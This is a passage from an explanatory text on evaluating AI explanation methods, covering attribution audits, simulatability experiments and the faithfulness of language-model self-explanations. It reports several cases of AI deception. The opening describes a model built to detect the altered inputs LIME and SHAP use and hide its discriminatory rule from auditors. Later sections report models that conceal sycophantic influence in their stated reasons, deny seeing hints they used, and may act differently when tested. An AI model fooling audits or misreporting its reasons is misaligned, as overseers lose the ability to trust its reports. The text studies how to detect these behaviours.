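If the lender buys its model from another company, a dishonest seller who knows buyers will check the attributions can design the model to pass. LIME and SHAP both feed a model many altered copies of an input. A copy might combine one applicant's income with another's debts and postcode, and many of these combinations look unlike any real application. The seller can train a second model to recognise them. The product then uses the postcode for real applications and a harmless formula for the altered copies, so the attributions mostly describe the harmless formula.

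In 2020 Slack and others built models that discriminated by race or sex on real data, but LIME and SHAP often attributed the models' decisions to other features. A buyer who compares two products by their attributions could therefore prefer the discriminatory one because its explanations look fairer.

The lender can protect itself by testing the product only on real applications. It can look for pairs of applicants who have nearly the same income, debt and payment history but live in different districts, and check whether the product treats them differently. The seller's trick doesn't work against this test, because the product has to use its real rule on real applicants.

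### Comparing language models in words

A developer can compare the tendencies of two language models by giving both the same questions and having a third model describe how their answers differ. The lender might learn that one model writes longer answers and the other more often agrees with applicants who have misunderstood the rules.

A description like this adds no information to the answers, but it can save the developer from reading thousands of them. The model that writes it may leave out the important difference or report one that doesn't exist. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, for example, the automated tester lost evidence of sabotage while combining its notes.

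The developer should therefore treat each reported difference as a hypothesis. She could write 200 new questions that each contain a false claim about the lender's rules and count how often each model agrees. If one agrees 12 times and the other 45 times, she can choose using those counts rather than the description. To find out whether such descriptions are useful in general, researchers could run Davis and colleagues' test, giving everyone a sample of answers and only some people the description too.

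### Testing on shifted data instead

When a developer can get labelled data from the setting where she will use the model, she should usually test both models on those data. In the newsgroup case, the two models differed by 11.7 percentage points on web pages. By the earlier formula for comparing two percentages, about 260 labelled pages would have given an 80% chance of detecting that gap. A person can label a page as Christian or atheist in seconds. Reading six documents with explanations is faster still, but the person may choose the wrong model and won't learn how large the gap is.

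Explanations can reduce the number of loans the test needs by showing which loans to test. To detect the 5-point difference between its two versions, the lender would need about 900 recent loans from all districts. If an attribution leads it to suspect the postcode, it can test only loans from that district, where the gap is 50 points and one or two dozen would be enough. The lender could also find the district without an explanation by running both versions on new applications and listing those on which they disagree. This requires no labels, and in the example every disagreement would come from the same postcode.

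But the lender can't label new loans quickly, because it may take years to learn who repays. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, see explanations as especially useful when a developer has no labelled data for measuring a model's performance. In their test, people see a text that two models classify the same way, with each model's most important words highlighted, and say which model is more reasonable. A confident right answer scores 1, an unsure one 0.5, and wrong answers lose the same amounts. Two of the nine methods they compare highlight words at random, which is a useful control because a method that can't beat random highlights hasn't helped people compare the models.

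The lender could delay choosing between the versions and send the applications on which they disagree to a loan officer who knows the district. The versions disagreed on 3% of the old applications. Some of those applicants would get loans that version B would have refused, and in time the lender would learn whether they repaid.

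## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Once the lender's scoring model is in service, its loan officers begin to form expectations about it. One officer may believe that the model penalizes debt heavily, and another that it doesn't penalize a single late payment. Each has a mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves. Nobody can observe mental models directly, and Davis and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to measure understanding. An officer might describe the scoring model well and still be surprised by its next decision, so researchers usually test whether people can predict a model's outputs.

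Davis and colleagues propose three tasks. In the simplest, people study past inputs and outputs, then predict the model's output for inputs they haven't seen. For a program that acts over time, such as one that plays a game, they can predict its next move or several moves ahead.

In the second task, people study several models, then see new outputs and say which model, if any, produced them. The task uses several models because people who think about only one may overestimate how well they understand it. For example, a loan officer who predicts that a model will refuse an applicant with large debts will usually be right, but the same prediction would usually be right for almost any other lender's model.

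The last task measures how quickly people learn. They study examples for as long as they like, test themselves, and go back to the examples if they do badly. An explanation could be useful even if everyone ends up equally accurate, because people who see it may reach that accuracy in half the time.

### Simulatability gain

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. The effect of an explanation on it is a simple difference:

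simulatability gain = accuracy after seeing explanations − accuracy without them

Suppose the officers see the refused applicant from earlier, who earns 40, owes 30, has one late payment and scores −1.3. The lender asks whether the model would approve her if she paid off 10 of her debt. An officer who knows only her file and her score has to guess. Another officer also has the attributions, which show that the applicant's debt lowers her score by 1.0 compared with the average debt of 20. Paying off 10 would bring her debt to the average and raise her score to −0.3, so the model would still refuse her. If officers answer 60% of such questions correctly without attributions and 80% with them, the attributions improve their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

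This question tests counterfactual simulatability, because it concerns an edited version of an input whose output the officer already knows. In a forward test, he predicts the output for a new applicant, and the researchers must not show him the explanation for that applicant. The attributions add up to the difference between her score and the average score, so he could add them to the average to get her score without learning how the model works. Davis and colleagues seem to overlook this when they describe their first task, in which one group receives explanations along with the new inputs.

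Studies should explain the model's behavior on some cases and test people on others. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identify three earlier studies that used the same cases for both. People can also often predict an accurate model by working out the right answer themselves. A loan officer with good judgment would seem to understand a loan model even if he had never seen it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which means someone who always gives the true answer scores only 50%.

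### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would call a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a model would put a person's annual income above $50,000, based on a table of facts about that person. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations and then with explanations of its outputs for the original inputs.

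Besides LIME, the researchers tested four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor gives a rule such as "if this word is present, the output will almost certainly be positive".
- Prototype shows the stored example that the model found most similar to the input. It needs a model built to classify in this way.
- Decision boundary edits the input step by step until the output changes.
- Composite combines LIME and the other three.

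The table shows the gains in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

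Of these gains, only LIME's on the income data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Hase and Bansal call these two clear evidence, which seems too strong. Even if none of the explanations had any effect, we would expect about one of the 20 results to be significant by chance. The margins of error are also wide, from about ±8 to ±13 points, so several of the other methods could have real effects that the experiment was too small to detect.

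A correct explanation may not help people predict what a model will do. In one example, the model had judged a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The edited review said "teary" instead, and the model judged it negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the edited one. LIME gave small weights to all the words that had changed, which wrongly suggested that the output would stay the same. After seeing explanations, people gave only 7 correct answers out of 13, and no method improved on their earlier answers. To predict what an edit will do, people need to know which features the output depends on, and a list of features that were enough to produce the output doesn't necessarily show this.

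People's ratings of the explanations did little to identify the useful ones. People rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons on a seven-point scale, and Composite was among the highest rated, although it produced no clear gain. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Predicting image classifiers

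In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that Hase and Bansal's participants always predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs twice, with explanations the second time. Practice alone could have improved their answers. If it did, the gains from explanations were even smaller than those in the table.

Colin and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one kind of explanation or none. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested them on three image classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, like the one in the LIME experiment. The second distinguished two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. They could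 look back at the examples, but they saw no explanations for the new images.

A control group saw highlights that were unrelated to the classifier and marked only the parts of an image that naturally attract the eye. This tested whether any coloured highlights make people pay more attention to the task. The next table gives the gain over people who saw no highlights, averaged over the three rounds, for the control group and three of the six attribution methods.

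| Highlights | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Plain gradients | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Eye-catching regions | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Without highlights, people were right about 62% of the time for huskies and wolves, 75% for leaves and 60% for foxes. Grad-CAM produced a large, statistically significant gain of 20.9 points. SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and leaves. None of the six methods helped with foxes.

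The likely reason is that an attribution shows which part of an image affected the classifier's output, but not which property of that part mattered. If the highlights fall on snow, a person can infer the rule "snow means wolf" and apply it to the next image. Highlights on a fox's ears don't show whether their width, colour or pointed shape matters, and both kinds of fox have ears. Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less the highlights helped. This fits the explanation, but with only three pairs of classes, something else about the foxes could be responsible.

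*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* also found that people can learn what an attribution highlights without becoming much better at predicting a model's output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a neural network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For every image, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's outputs, and half also saw highlights on the examples.

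The highlights changed what people noticed. When people who saw them listed features the network seemed to use, 84% were things that an attribution can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% in the group without highlights. The rest were general properties such as lighting or background. But accuracy at predicting whether the network would be right was only 60.7% with highlights, compared with 55.1% without. The network was wrong on 8 of the 14 images, so always predicting that it would be wrong would have scored 57.1%, better than the group without highlights and not much worse than the group with them.

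Davis and colleagues' figures on people's inaccurate expectations, 67.3% predicted correct against 42.9% actually correct, come from this experiment. The 42.9% is a poor measure of the network's accuracy, because the researchers chose 6 images that it got right and 8 that it got wrong. Half of the examples showed correct outputs, so 50% is a fairer comparison, and by that standard participants were still too optimistic by about 17 points instead of 24. The figures combine people with and without highlights, so they don't show that explanations caused the optimism.

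*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on a similar task, with 166 people who had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three images with highlights, estimated how often the classifier was right about that kind of object, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

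| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, and better than guided backpropagation on the first. But every group saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods improved people's predictions. People might have done as well by answering "correct" every time. The results are more useful for testing the measures that researchers use in place of experiments like this one. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures of explanation quality, although people predicted the classifier best with Grad-CAM. Colin and colleagues likewise found that faithfulness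 scores didn't predict which explanations would help people.

### Seeing the whole formula

The experiments so far gave people clues about models that were too complicated to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a model whose formula is short and visible to them, using a model that predicts apartment prices in New York. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants altogether, far more than any other study described here.

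In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Some had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had a model that used all eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the model's predictions. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models nearly always made the same prediction, so the groups with a model differed almost only in how it looked. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

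The formula stayed on the screen throughout. Unlike an attribution, it doesn't spoil the test, because people still have to apply it to the apartment to get the answer.

As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst of the four groups, although they could have used it to calculate every prediction exactly. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, had the same result. The researchers suspect that the longer formula overwhelmed people.

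Being able to predict the model also didn't help people notice when it was wrong. One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. They could see how much each bathroom added, but to catch the mistake they also had to notice that the apartment was unusual.

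The later experiments suggest that people missed the mistake because the formula drew their attention away from the apartment. When people estimated the prices themselves before they saw any model, those with a visible formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen displayed a message that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. At the lender, a note that few past applicants had debts this large might therefore help an officer more than the weights would. These experiments show that a person can predict a model well and still accept its mistakes. Whether explanations improve people's decisions in general is a separate question.

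### How complete and how accurate?

An explanation that is easy to read usually leaves something out. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues distinguished two ways a simplified explanation can fall short. It can lack completeness, which is how much of the system it covers, or soundness, which is how accurately it describes the parts it covers.

Suppose an applicant earns 60, owes 30 and has one late payment. The lender's formula gives 3.0 − 3.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, so the application is rejected. An officer whose explanation is sound but incomplete because it leaves out late payments would calculate 0.5 and wrongly expect an approval. Another officer's explanation is complete but unsound because it includes all three features but subtracts 0.2 points for a late payment instead of 0.8. He would calculate 0.3 and also expect an approval.

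Kulesza and colleagues found that more complete explanations helped people using a music recommender form better mental models. Davis and colleagues quote the study's finding that when the explanations' soundness was very low, people found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

This seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, where the eight-feature formula was complete and perfectly sound but led to the worst predictions, but the tasks were different. Someone learning how a recommender works can benefit from knowing that it considers what similar listeners like, even without knowing the exact weight. Guessing a price from eight features requires mental arithmetic, and each extra feature adds a step. Colin and colleagues describe the same trade-off, noting that a list of all a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but unusable. The lender could test how much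 detail its officers can handle by giving different groups explanations of different lengths and comparing their predictions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has given them an accurate mental model. One reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, define as overestimating one's understanding of a topic. Rozenblit and Keil described it in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood familiar things, write a detailed explanation of how those things worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were consistently lower.

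The illusion is weaker for facts, stories and procedures. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge how well they know these much more accurately. A loan officer probably knows whether he remembers the score needed for approval, but he is more likely to be wrong about whether he understands how the model arrives at a score.

Explanations of single outputs may encourage the illusion, because each one seems to explain its own case fully but leaves the reader to work out how the whole model behaves. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this in people without technical training who used additive explanations, the same kind as the lender's table of attributions. People felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding. In the loan example, an officer who reads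 that debt contributed −1.0 may feel that he knows how the model treats debt. To predict what happens when the debt rises by 5, he has to realise that the −1.0 came from owing 10 more than average, so 5 more would contribute another −0.5.

The lender could reduce the illusion by having officers predict several decisions before asking them whether they understand the model. But a drop in their confidence wouldn't show what they had misunderstood. According to the title of Meyers et al.'s paper, explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion, so people may become more modest in general. The predictions are more informative because they show which cases the officers get wrong.

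### Learning something new from a model

Davis and colleagues include a second question in this use, whether a person can learn something interesting from the model. The person uses the model to learn about loans, leaves or birds, and may want to manage without it afterwards. So to test whether a loan officer has learned about lending, the lender should compare his judgements with what borrowers did, not with the model's outputs.

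The two kinds of test can give opposite results if the model is wrong. A doctor who studied the readable pneumonia model described earlier could have learned all its rules, including the false one that asthma lowers the risk of death. She would then have predicted the model's outputs perfectly but understood pneumonia less well than before. Colin and colleagues' leaf experiment was meant to show whether people could discover a classifier's strategy, but it too scored them against the classifier's outputs. The classifier's accuracy therefore limits how far the gain of almost 10 points is evidence that people learned about leaves.

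Users want to learn from models. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from new birdwatchers to experts. The researchers showed them four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar examples, concepts, and prototypes that match parts of the bird to parts of known birds. Participants said they would use explanations to learn to identify birds on their own. They also wanted to know when to trust the app, how to give it better photographs and recordings, and what feedback to send its developers.

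Participants preferred concepts and prototypes, which pick out parts of the bird and resemble the way people explain an identification. A heatmap over a bird's head has the same weakness as highlights on a fox's ears, since a beginner still doesn't know what to look for. The study measured participants' intentions but not their birdwatching skills. The explanations were mock-ups, because the researchers had no access to the app's models. Real explanations might be less clear, or might show that the app relies on the branch behind the bird. A direct test would have beginners identify birds without the app, use it for a month with or without explanations, and then identify new birds without it.

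A study of chess players came closer to measuring what people had learned. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In 2023 Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that human players might not know. They kept those that they could teach to another program and that seemed uncommon in human games. Four grandmasters then solved positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set.

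In this case, predicting the model's moves is a good measure of learning chess, because a player who finds AlphaZero's moves more often is usually playing better. But the study had only four players. It also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts, so the grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the program's style or to the exercise. The players saw selected examples with no explanation in words, and had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common.

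## Do a language model's explanations let people predict it?

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary words, so readers don't have to learn what a SHAP value means. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify an answer afterward. But the model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can be fluent and sensible and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

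Suppose the lender has a language model assess applications, and an officer adds a note to one file saying he expects a refusal. The model recommends refusing the applicant and explains that her debts are high for her income. When the lender deletes the note and runs the model again, it recommends approval. The explanation is plausible, because people would judge it factually correct and coherent, but it isn't faithful, because it leaves out the note that changed the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists a tendency to agree with the user among the reasons models write coherent but misleading explanations.

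### Planting a hint

The officer's note works like the hints that researchers plant in prompts. In 2023, Turpin and others gave models prompts containing text that favoured a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that this text shifted the models' answers considerably, but that their written reasoning did not mention it. Researchers later found reasoning models that explicitly denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

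The test compares a model's answers with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it, and if it doesn't, the explanation shouldn't give the hint as the reason. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their verdicts on moral disputes after the user had given an opinion. When the opinion had changed the verdict, the models cited it at most 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer, attributed the verdict to the opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference. Neither kind of explanation helps a reader tell whether the opinion changed the verdict.

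A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a changed recommendation in a single comparison might be due to chance. The lender should run the file many times with the note and many times without it. It should also ask for an explanation in both conditions, since *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking for one can make a model's answers worse.

The hint test only checks whether a model reports a hint that researchers planted, so a model that reports every hint could still misdescribe its other reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such hints sway newer models less often, which leaves the test with fewer cases to measure.

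### Checking an explanation against new questions

If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to give the same answer about penguins. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a test of counterfactual simulatability. A language model wrote follow-up questions related to an explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. The researchers then put the questions to the model and calculated:

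precision = follow-up answers that people inferred correctly ÷ follow-up questions for which the explanation implied an answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions, and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the models explained themselves before or after answering.

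People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so the ratings weren't just noise. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

The 80% is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues had no control group that predicted the answers without explanations, and guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. They did show that the measure can detect bad explanations. When they made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

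### Finding out why a model did something odd

Both kinds of test rely on questions that researchers or their programs devised. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to study odd behaviour that arises by itself in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
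2. Screen. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. Investigate. An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit it collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of error. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

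Other edits ruled out rival explanations. The error rate was about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower", so the problem wasn't limited to the words "max" and "min". Removing all the surrounding code left the rate at about 93%, so the context wasn't responsible. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than on the arithmetic, even though it often traced each step correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. They discarded the cases in between because, with 30 responses per batch, a rate can move by 20 points by chance. The false claims are still plausible, since each describes an edit that the agent had thought worth trying.

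They then had a language model read a conversation and estimate the probability that a claim about it was true. In some conditions, this predictor could also read the target model's internal activity with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The table shows how often the predictor gave a higher probability to a true claim about Gemma than to a false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

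| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini significantly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with claims about a second target, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or showing more of the output made no difference.

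The output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For the natural language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in words, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictor had to guess the connection and could get it wrong. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

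CHIVE also found misleading self-explanations without any planted hint. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. Random picks would include it about as often, so popularity seems to have mattered little, unless being last was itself a disadvantage.

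### Where self-explanations do help

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by testing 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the cases came from tables of facts about people, such as medical records or income data, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted a tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, both with and without its explanation.

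The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated the share of its errors that the explanations removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80% gives 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. The models' normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

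Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, for example, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

To test whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that another model couldn't supply, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were always better for predicting their behavior, but only slightly.

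| Models explained | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It is, but a model without such knowledge provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The predictors probably learned mostly how a sensible model would approach the task.

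*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. A model's chain of thought helped a predictor most with that model's own answers to other questions, but it also helped with different models' answers. Llama's chain of thought raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points on Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on other models' answers. The next table compares the gains from chains of thought with those from other explanations, including attributions that a program had turned into sentences.

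| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the sentence that mattered most helped much more than the model's own justification or a fluent rewrite. Reasoning written before the answer may not have the same advantage on other tasks, since Chen and colleagues found it had almost none on yes-or-no questions.

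The favourable results don't extend to odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave five different predictors untrained models' explanations of behaviour that CHIVE had found, and none improved. They suggest that the results differ from those on tabular data because the tasks differ. When a model judges patients by a dozen listed facts, its explanation can name the facts that matter. But when a model does something more surprising, such as misreading code because of the parameter names, its explanation probably won't mention the names.

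### Training a model to predict itself

Researchers can also train models to give more faithful explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a second language model read the target model's reasoning about a question with a planted hint and predict what the target would answer without the hint. They train the target towards reasoning that makes this prediction correct and away from reasoning that doesn't. When the prediction is wrong, they have the target rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence.

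The model still follows hints after training with this method. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The model agreed with the user both before and after training. After training, though, it wrote that eating the doughnut would normally count as wrong and that it was adjusting its answer to match the user's view.

With planted hints, the predictor's score rose by 35 points. On one set of logic problems, it detected 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In a more general setting, where the new questions might concern a different entity or ask for the least instead of the most, the score rose by only 2 points. The two gains use different measures, so their sizes can't be compared directly. But training in one setting didn't improve results in the other. Training on hints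 didn't even transfer well to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to explain itself in general.

Karvonen and colleagues used more varied material, training models to answer yes or no to claims from CHIVE about the models' own behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes for every moral dispute tested when asked whether removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. After training on about 37,000 claims, none of them designed around planted hints, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. A much larger Qwen model improved less, answering yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

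Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the claims in them were confident and specific but often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so wrong claims could reduce their accuracy more.

Training a model to explain its old behaviour may also change how it behaves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, limited this by penalising changes in the model's ordinary answers. Some behaviour still changed, but the explanations tended to change with it. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

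It is still unclear whether a model can learn to explain its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on identical claims about themselves and each other, and found no such advantage. They suspect that the effect is fragile, or that it appears only with more training data when the behaviour is so varied. If other models do equally well, a developer could use any capable model to study the behaviour, without retraining the model she wants to explain.

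### Running the edit instead

In most of these experiments, programs took the place of people. Chen and colleagues used people for one of their two tasks, but chose them with a qualifying exam and told them to treat the task as a matter of logic. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and programs, and explanations improved the predictions of both. The weaker of its two programs gained about 30 points and the stronger about 15. As with the simulated users described earlier, a program's gain doesn't show how much a loan officer would gain, or whether he would notice when a fluent explanation was wrong.

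A developer who can use the model has little need to predict what an edit would do, because she can make the edit and see. At the lender, she would run the file 30 times with the officer's note and 30 times without it, and compare the recommendations. Even a full CHIVE investigation, with its many experiments and checks, costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. A self-explanation can still help her choose which edits to try first.

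Karvonen and colleagues accept this point, and treat their test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The refused applicant can't run the lender's model or see the officer's note, so she has only the explanation to go by. None of these experiments tested people in her position.

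## Does a person with a model and its explanations do better than either alone?

A loan officer with an applicant in front of him has to make a decision, whether or not he understands the score. Davis and colleagues ask whether he decides better with the model than he would on his own, and also better than the model would without him. In the invented figures used earlier, officers alone predicted repayment correctly 70% of the time and the score alone 85%. Officers who saw the score reached 83%, and officers who also saw the attributions reached 86%. People easily confuse three claims about such figures:

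- The team beats the person, as officers with the score do.
- The team beats the better of the two, which researchers call complementary performance. The officers manage this only with the attributions.
- The explanation adds to the prediction, as the attributions do here.

Which claim matters depends on whether the lender could use the score alone. If the law requires a person to make the decision, it is enough for the officer to do better with the model and its explanations than he would unaided. Otherwise, he has to improve on the score to justify his time.

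### Where a team can gain

Suppose the officer and the score each judge the same 100 loans. Both are right about 64 of them and both are wrong about 9. They disagree about the other 27, and because a borrower either repays or doesn't, one of them must be right each time. The score is right about 21 of these loans and the officer about 6. If the officer keeps his answer whenever the score agrees with it, then:

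correct decisions = 64 + right scores he accepts (out of 21) + wrong scores he rejects (out of 6)

An officer who accepts 17 of the model's correct scores and rejects 2 of its wrong ones gets 83 loans right. If the attributions help him accept 19 and reject 3, he gets 86 right. He can't get more than 91 right, because he has no warning about the 9 loans that both he and the model misjudge.

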